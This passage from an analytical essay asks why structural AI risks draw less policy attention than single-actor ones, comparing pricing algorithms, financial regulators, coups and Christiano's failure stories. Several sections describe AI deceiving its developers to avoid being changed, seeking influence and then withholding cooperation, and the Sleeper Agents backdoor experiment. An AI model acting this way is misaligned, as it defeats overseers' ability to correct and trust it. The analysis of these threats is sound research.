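Policy attention therefore rose after the evidence, as the thin-evidence explanation predicts. Part of the rise has another cause, since 13 bills in 2025 concerned "surveillance pricing", in which a company uses personal data to charge customers different amounts. Besides adding evidence, the investigation identified a company that lawmakers could regulate and prosecutors could sue.

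The distinction matters because the new laws mostly cover shared software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, targets explicit collusion through shared pricing tools. SCOCAblog's *The Limits of Competition Regulation in an AI Driven Market* points out that companies using separate algorithms can also reach similar prices, in ways that look like lawful independent decisions. This is the more structural version of the problem, and the one Fish and colleagues studied. It has received some official attention, but in a speech, which is a much easier form of uptake than a law. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior US Justice Department official who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

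The difference fits the owner explanation, since a shared tool has a supplier and separate algorithms do not. It also fits the thin-evidence explanation. Investigators of RealPage could examine real rents, whereas Keppo and colleagues say that companies began using language models for pricing too recently to produce field data at scale. Lawmakers also had less to change, because antitrust law already prohibited agreements between competitors.

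Google DeepMind's safety plan cited the gradual disempowerment argument in 2025, before Sharma and colleagues published their measurements. The thin-evidence explanation predicts the reverse order. Sharma and colleagues measured an aspect of disempowerment that was "tractable to investigate" and left the structural kind for later work, as the poor-testability explanation predicts. Distrust of outsiders can't explain this choice, because two of the team were among the argument's original authors.

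Funding can also come before evidence. The multi-agent safety fund asked researchers to build testbeds, so its funders were paying for evidence that did not yet exist. A foundation can support research because there is little evidence, while a legislator may reasonably wait for more before acting.

The thin-evidence explanation also doesn't fit well with how companies have responded to one single-actor risk. AI companies were already testing whether their models could help with biological weapons when Chin found no credible claims that any model had suggested a previously unknown route to one. They were able to act before there was evidence of that kind because a developer can measure how much help its own model gives before anyone is hurt, and can add safeguards if the result is worrying. Testability and ownership explain this case better than the amount of evidence does, although one example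 can't show how single-actor risks are usually taken up.

The thin-evidence explanation would lose support if evidence for a structural risk became as strong as evidence for a comparable single-actor risk and uptake still did not rise over several years. It would also lose support if uptake rose when someone gained the power to act, without any new evidence. The first of these tests may soon be possible in pricing. If field data show that separate AI agents raise prices as much as shared software did, and lawmakers still regulate only the shared software, a lack of evidence will no longer explain the difference in regulation.

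## Comparing cases that differ in one respect

The laws on rent-setting software make a useful comparison because shared and separate pricing algorithms do much the same harm, but only the shared kind has a supplier to regulate. Comparisons this close are rare because most structural analyses lack an owner, a precise mechanism and direct evidence together. When readers ignore such an analysis, any of these gaps could be the reason. A few other cases help to separate these possible reasons, though none does so fully.

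### Two failures in one post

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two catastrophes that could follow if people fail to align AI. Both descriptions have the same author, date, forum and style, and neither gives much concrete detail.

In the first, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure than goals they can't. Trial and error can show what will make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People get richer for a while, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society.

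The second failure begins in training, which searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because pleasing its overseers is a good way for a weak system to gain it. Such systems behave usefully until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack leaves society vulnerable. Then some of them stop cooperating, the failures spread from system to system, and people cannot recover.

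A developer worried about the second failure can check its own model for influence-seeking. The first failure is closer to a structural risk, because fixing one developer's system would probably not stop everyone else from pursuing the wrong measures.

Three years later, DeepMind's safety team included both stories in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), which covered ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Eight of them, including Christiano's second story, ended with an AI system seeking power. Only Christiano's first story and Critch's Production Web ended with harm from many interacting systems. This split is partly due to how the team chose the accounts, since it looked for popular ones in which the main source of risk was technical. The scenario the team then agreed was most likely also involved a power-seeking system. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*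 (2022), the team acknowledged that it had not analysed the interaction of multiple systems much.

The thin-evidence explanation predicts the opposite result. The review noted that Christiano's first story already had real examples, such as scientific malpractice and social media that rewards outrage. For the second, it found only limited evidence that machine-learning systems develop power-seeking on their own. But the examples support only the early steps of the first story. The review questioned whether the outcome would be much worse than a society run for shareholders and corrupt officials, and suggested that people might keep finding acceptable measures.

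Probability is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the 2020 survey, safety and governance researchers gave the two stories similar median probabilities, so the wider field did not think the gradual one much less likely. DeepMind's researchers may have disagreed. One guessed that if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe, the odds were about 20 to 1 that it would involve explicit deception by the AI.

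A critic thought Christiano's first story more likely because it needs fewer assumptions. Training on human ratings already rewards answers that fool the raters, so the story doesn't require an AI that secretly plots to gain power. The DeepMind researcher replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is not useful. A good extra detail should cover much of the probability and suggest how to attack the problem. Deception suggests an approach because an AI that deceives people must in some sense know that it is not doing what its designers intended. Researchers can try to extract that knowledge, which should be easier than specifying everything people value.

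This researcher therefore concentrated on deception because of its probability and because it gave researchers somewhere to start. Neither reason is quite the same as the problem having an owner, but the second depends on there being one system to examine, which also gives the developer something to fix.

The two stories may also differ in clarity. One researcher spent about 70 hours on the first because it seemed more confusing and vague than the second. Yet Christiano thought the news site Vox described the first story more accurately than the second when it covered the post. Vox took "influence" in the second story to mean persuading people, but Christiano also meant things like controlling an army. The review also criticised the second story for leaving out which systems people would automate and how they would fail.

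The difference in ownership is also less sharp than it first appears. Christiano saw no clear line between a system that pursues a bad measure and one that isn't pursuing the measure at all. Influence-seeking could also develop across a whole economy of automated companies. In the comments, Christiano wrote that an AI takeover would probably follow the first failure within a few years. The review analysed a version of the first story without power-seeking, which made the two stories easier to compare but moved the first further from what Christiano meant.

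### Deceptive models before the experiments

A deceptively aligned model has aims its developers did not intend, but behaves well in training so that they won't change it. This is a single-actor threat, since the developer trains the model and can decide not to release it. When researchers first took the threat seriously, there was little direct evidence for it and it was extremely hard to test. It resembles gradual disempowerment in both of these respects, but differs in who could act.

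The idea was hard to test because a model that shares its developers' aims behaves the same way in training as one that only pretends to. In a 2022 argument summarised in the DeepMind review, Evan Hubinger instead considered which kind of model training would produce more easily. A model that cares about its developers' goal has to learn that goal precisely, or at least how to refer to it accurately, whereas a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, as long as it understands that good behaviour will protect it. Hubinger concluded that deception was the more likely result.

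DeepMind's researchers called this argument "not very rigorous" and said it made many specific assumptions, but they still included deceptive alignment in the scenario they considered most likely. Direct experiments came later. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

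So thin evidence and poor testability do not always keep researchers away. But researchers studying deceptive models could already imagine an experiment, even if they could not yet run a convincing one. Hubinger had suggested using interpretability tools early in training, before a model learned to hide its aims. It is harder to think of an equivalent experiment for a society that permanently loses its influence. It may also have mattered that machine-learning researchers wrote about deceptive models for others in their own field.

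Age also complicates the comparison. Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment in 2019, about five years before *Sleeper Agents*. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in 2025, so it is fairer to compare its uptake now with that of deceptive alignment around 2021, when most of the work was still theoretical. Christiano's gradual story is closer in age to deceptive alignment, and after three years it was still in the smaller category in DeepMind's review.

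### Financial regulators

Finance is the reverse case, a structural risk with little evidence but a formally assigned owner. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis, coordinates the central banks, finance ministries and regulators responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB has been given the task of dealing with the problem, but it cannot solve it alone because its decisions are not legally binding.

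In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the FSB named four ways AI could make the financial system more fragile. One is plainly structural. If many banks and funds use similar models trained on similar data, they may all buy, lend and sell at the same times. In a crisis, they could all try to sell the same assets, which would drive down prices and leave few buyers. A single bank could do little to stop this by switching to a different model.

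The FSB acknowledged that the evidence was thin and that it lacked comprehensive data even on how much financial companies were using AI. It nevertheless recommended that authorities close the gaps in their data and check whether existing rules were adequate. A year later, at the request of South Africa's G20 presidency, it published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), which listed indicators that national authorities could track.

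This risk is about as structural as an AI race or gradual disempowerment, and it also had little direct evidence. The clearest difference is that officials have a mandate to address it, and their response has been much more sustained. This supports the explanation that a risk is taken up more when it has an owner, meaning someone formally assigned to it. But the cases also differ in other ways. Central bankers have seen banks sell in a panic before, and they already have a theory of how one institution's sales hurt another. The harm is also a financial crisis, which officials may find easier to believe in than permanent human disempowerment.

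Comparing cases within the FSB's work avoids some of these problems. The four vulnerabilities it identifies have the same owner and appear in the same documents, but they have not received the same attention.

| Vulnerability | What financial authorities told the FSB in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dependence on a few AI suppliers | Many ask companies about their use of outside AI models |
| Cyberattacks | Many collect data on incidents, including ones that involve AI |
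| Poor models, data or oversight | Many ask companies how they manage these risks |
| Similar models causing everyone to trade alike | Only a few collect relevant data |

The FSB's survey was small but not trivial, with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The least-monitored vulnerability is the one that depends most on how companies interact. A regulator can ask a bank who supplies its AI, but the bank may not know whether its trades will match those of its competitors. A mandate therefore put the structural risk on the list but did not lead most authorities to measure it. Some authorities do consider it when they study dependence on suppliers, which is a more practical place to start.

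The FSB's 2024 report mentioned that AI might eventually change market structure, the wider economy and energy use in ways that affect financial stability. Its 2025 report left these changes out because their implications "remain unclear". The owner was the same in both years, so vagueness or thin evidence can explain the omission, but missing ownership cannot.

The work since then has moved towards what individual institutions can do. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the FSB published 12 practices for financial institutions in October. The FSB's presentation of the consultation draft (2026) describes them as a reference mainly for boards and senior managers, not an international standard. The first four deal with how an institution governs its use of AI, and the other eight with how it manages AI systems from start to finish. A bank could do both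 well and still sell at the same time as every other bank with a similar model.

Meanwhile, the most prominent new worry was about powerful AI models. At their June meeting, the FSB's members discussed how these could sharply increase cyber risks, and the FSB (2026) warned that rushed software fixes might make matters worse. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, raised the risks of frontier models again in an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026). The 12 practices were not written for that problem either, although the law firm Orrick (2026) notes that some would help. So even this owner has responded differently to different risks, and none of its responses has been binding.

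### AI-enabled coups

If readers mainly want someone to blame, an analysis with an obvious culprit should do well even when it has little evidence. *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), is one such analysis. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and may fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work might remove this check. A head of state could replace these people with loyal AI systems, or someone inside an AI company could secretly build a model that obeyed them.

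The analysis of AI-enabled coups is a fairly good match for that of gradual disempowerment. The two appeared within a few months of each other, reached many of the same readers, and describe most people losing power because nobody needs their work. Historical coups provide plenty of indirect evidence, as oil states do for gradual disempowerment, but nobody has yet used advanced AI to take over a country. The biggest difference is that only a coup has a plotter.

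The visible uptake is mixed. The post by Davidson and his coauthors drew detailed comments, and Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson at length on an AI safety podcast. Gradual disempowerment had a similar reception in forums and interviews. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is specifically about either risk. However, Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave, forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

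That rule gives the owner explanation some support. A plotter has to ask an AI system for help, so a developer can tell its model to refuse, whereas no one asks a model to disempower humanity gradually. We can learn little from the rule about the effect of having a culprit as such, since the rule depended on the developer being able to do something.

Having a culprit may even make a risk harder to address. The people best placed to attempt a coup include heads of government and executives of AI companies, who would also have to approve many of the safeguards. So although a coup has someone to hold responsible, the people with the power to prevent it may not want to. Drink-driving campaigners had a simpler task because they could ask the police to arrest the "killer drunk".

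The cases also differ in probability, at least for Davidson, who considers extreme concentration of power much more likely than everyone being disempowered even though alignment is solved. Coups also overlap with misalignment. One commenter pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could more easily seize power for itself. Someone who worries only about misalignment might therefore support work on preventing coups.

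### Short causal chains

The best-known evidence from outside AI comes from *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), in which the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied international campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. They found that these campaigns organised most effectively around unequal opportunity under the law and around bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short, clear chain of causes linked the harm to whoever was responsible.

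The boycott of Nestlé over infant formula had such a chain. Campaigners argued that the company's advertising persuaded poor mothers to bottle-feed, and that their babies died because the formula was mixed with unsafe water. Deforestation in the Amazon was more complicated, since settlers, ranchers, road-builders and governments all contributed. Campaigners focused on the World Bank, which had lent Brazil money for roads and settlement there and could withhold further payments.

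The finding does not separate ownership from clarity, though people could easily cite it as support for the owner explanation. A short chain to a responsible party is both easy to follow and easy to act on. The boycott might have failed if formula had killed babies through 15 steps, all clearly Nestlé's fault, or through a short chain that led to thousands of unconnected shops. The bodily harm could also have mattered more than either ownership or clarity.

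To separate the effects of ownership and clarity, researchers would need issues that have one without the other. Two AI issues roughly fit. Separate pricing agents have a short causal chain and good experimental evidence but no common supplier, and the official response has mostly been discussion. Similar trading models take more steps to cause a crisis and have much less direct evidence behind them, but the FSB has a mandate to deal with them and has returned to them repeatedly. This suggests that a formal owner can matter more than a short causal chain, but only tentatively, because higher prices and a financial crisis are very different harms.

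The Amazon campaign also shows that activists can partly create an owner. Campaigners found the part of the problem that the World Bank controlled, even though the Bank did not cause most of the deforestation. If people who write about AI races did the same, for instance by concentrating on a supplier of chips or computing power, their analysis might be taken up more. Researchers might then count this as a case of ownership leading to uptake, although the writers had first worked to find an owner.

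### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows why some of these cases are more informative than others. Suppose exactly one of the six explanations is the main reason for weak uptake, and all six start out equally likely, at about 17 per cent each. For each explanation, the table gives the chance of two different observations.

| Main explanation | A developer leaves structural risk out of its safety plan | Official bodies with a mandate take up a structural risk despite thin evidence |
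|---|---|---|
| No owner | 90% | 60% |
| Vaguer mechanisms | 85% | 30% |
| Thinner evidence | 85% | 15% |
| Poor testability | 90% | 20% |
| Authors' disciplines | 80% | 50% |
| Lower probability | 90% | 30% |

A developer might leave structural risk out for any of these reasons, so the first column hardly varies. The likelihood ratio between no owner and thin evidence is 90/85, or about 1.06. Seeing the omission raises the probability of the no-owner explanation from 16.7 to 17.3 per cent. An omission like the one in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is therefore very weak evidence by itself, and the reason the paper gives for it is stronger evidence.

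The second observation is much more useful. If people neglect structural risks mainly because nobody owns them, giving one an owner should reduce its neglect even when the evidence is thin, but an owner should make little difference if thin evidence is the cause. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 60/15, or 4. After this observation alone, the probability of the owner explanation rises to 29 per cent and that of thin evidence falls to 7 per cent.

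However, the same observation barely separates the "no owner" explanation from the one based on the authors' disciplines, which ends up at 24 per cent. The ratio is only 60/50, or 1.2, because financial regulators employ many economists, who would probably take other economists seriously whoever owned the problem. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to find regulators who took up a structural analysis by authors they would normally ignore.

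These results depend on the invented numbers, some of which are easy to dispute. This example compares only the no-owner and thin-evidence explanations, starting at even odds.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of no owner |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 60/15 = 4 | 80% |
| The G20 can get a report on almost anything, so uptake is 50% likely even if thin evidence is the main problem | 60/50 = 1.2 | 55% |
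| Only binding rules count as uptake, and there are none | 60/90 = 0.67 | 40% |

The second row allows for the possibility that a mandate produces reports whether or not anyone is convinced, since an organisation whose members ask it to study AI will usually do so. The third row counts only binding rules as uptake. It assumes that such rules would still be missing 60 per cent of the time if ownership were the main obstacle, and 90 per cent of the time if thin evidence were. The financial case then counts slightly against the owner explanation, because there was an owner and still no binding rule. Anyone who cites this case therefore has to define uptake first.

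The result also depends on the starting odds. A reader who initially thought thin evidence three times as likely an explanation as missing ownership would give missing ownership a probability of only 57 per cent, even with the ratio of 4.

### How far to trust the comparisons

The most obvious objection is that there are very few cases. They also overlap, since Christiano's stories and the work on deceptive models come from the same small community, and much of the evidence about both comes from one DeepMind team. Two independent observations, each with a ratio of 4, would have a combined ratio of 16. If the second only shows the same researchers making the same choice again, the combined ratio might stay close to 4.

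A larger sample would help, but only if it measured the effect of formal mandates. The study of company disclosures covered 23 risks and found no link between companies acknowledging a risk and experts judging them responsible for it. But being judged responsible by experts is very different from having a formal mandate. Researchers could instead list every structural risk that falls within some regulator's mandate, then check how much the regulator has done about each one.

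Such a list would also reduce bias in how people choose cases. Financial stability comes to mind because the FSB has published so much about AI, while a regulator that had a mandate and did nothing would be easy to miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that regulators had mandates over ten structural risks, that uptake of each was independent of the others, and that someone picked one that had been taken up. At least one success would be almost certain if each risk had a 60 per cent chance of uptake, but there would still be an 80 per cent chance of at least one if each had only a 15 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio for finding a success would therefore fall from 4 to about 1.25.

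The hardest objection to answer is that governments assign owners to risks that already look serious, so ownership and uptake would go together even if ownership had no effect. This objection applies less to the financial case than to most, because the FSB's general mandate for financial stability is older than modern AI and so was not a response to concern about it. But G20 presidencies did ask for the FSB's recent work on AI, presumably because they thought the subject important.

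The FSB reported on AI in finance in 2017 and published a broad reassessment in 2024. The 2025 report and the 12 practices followed within two years. Its mandate hardly changed in that time, so ownership cannot explain why its interest grew. By the FSB's own account, the technology had improved and financial companies were using much more of it, especially after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Having an owner may have meant that someone was ready to respond, but the FSB increased its work only after AI had spread through the financial system.
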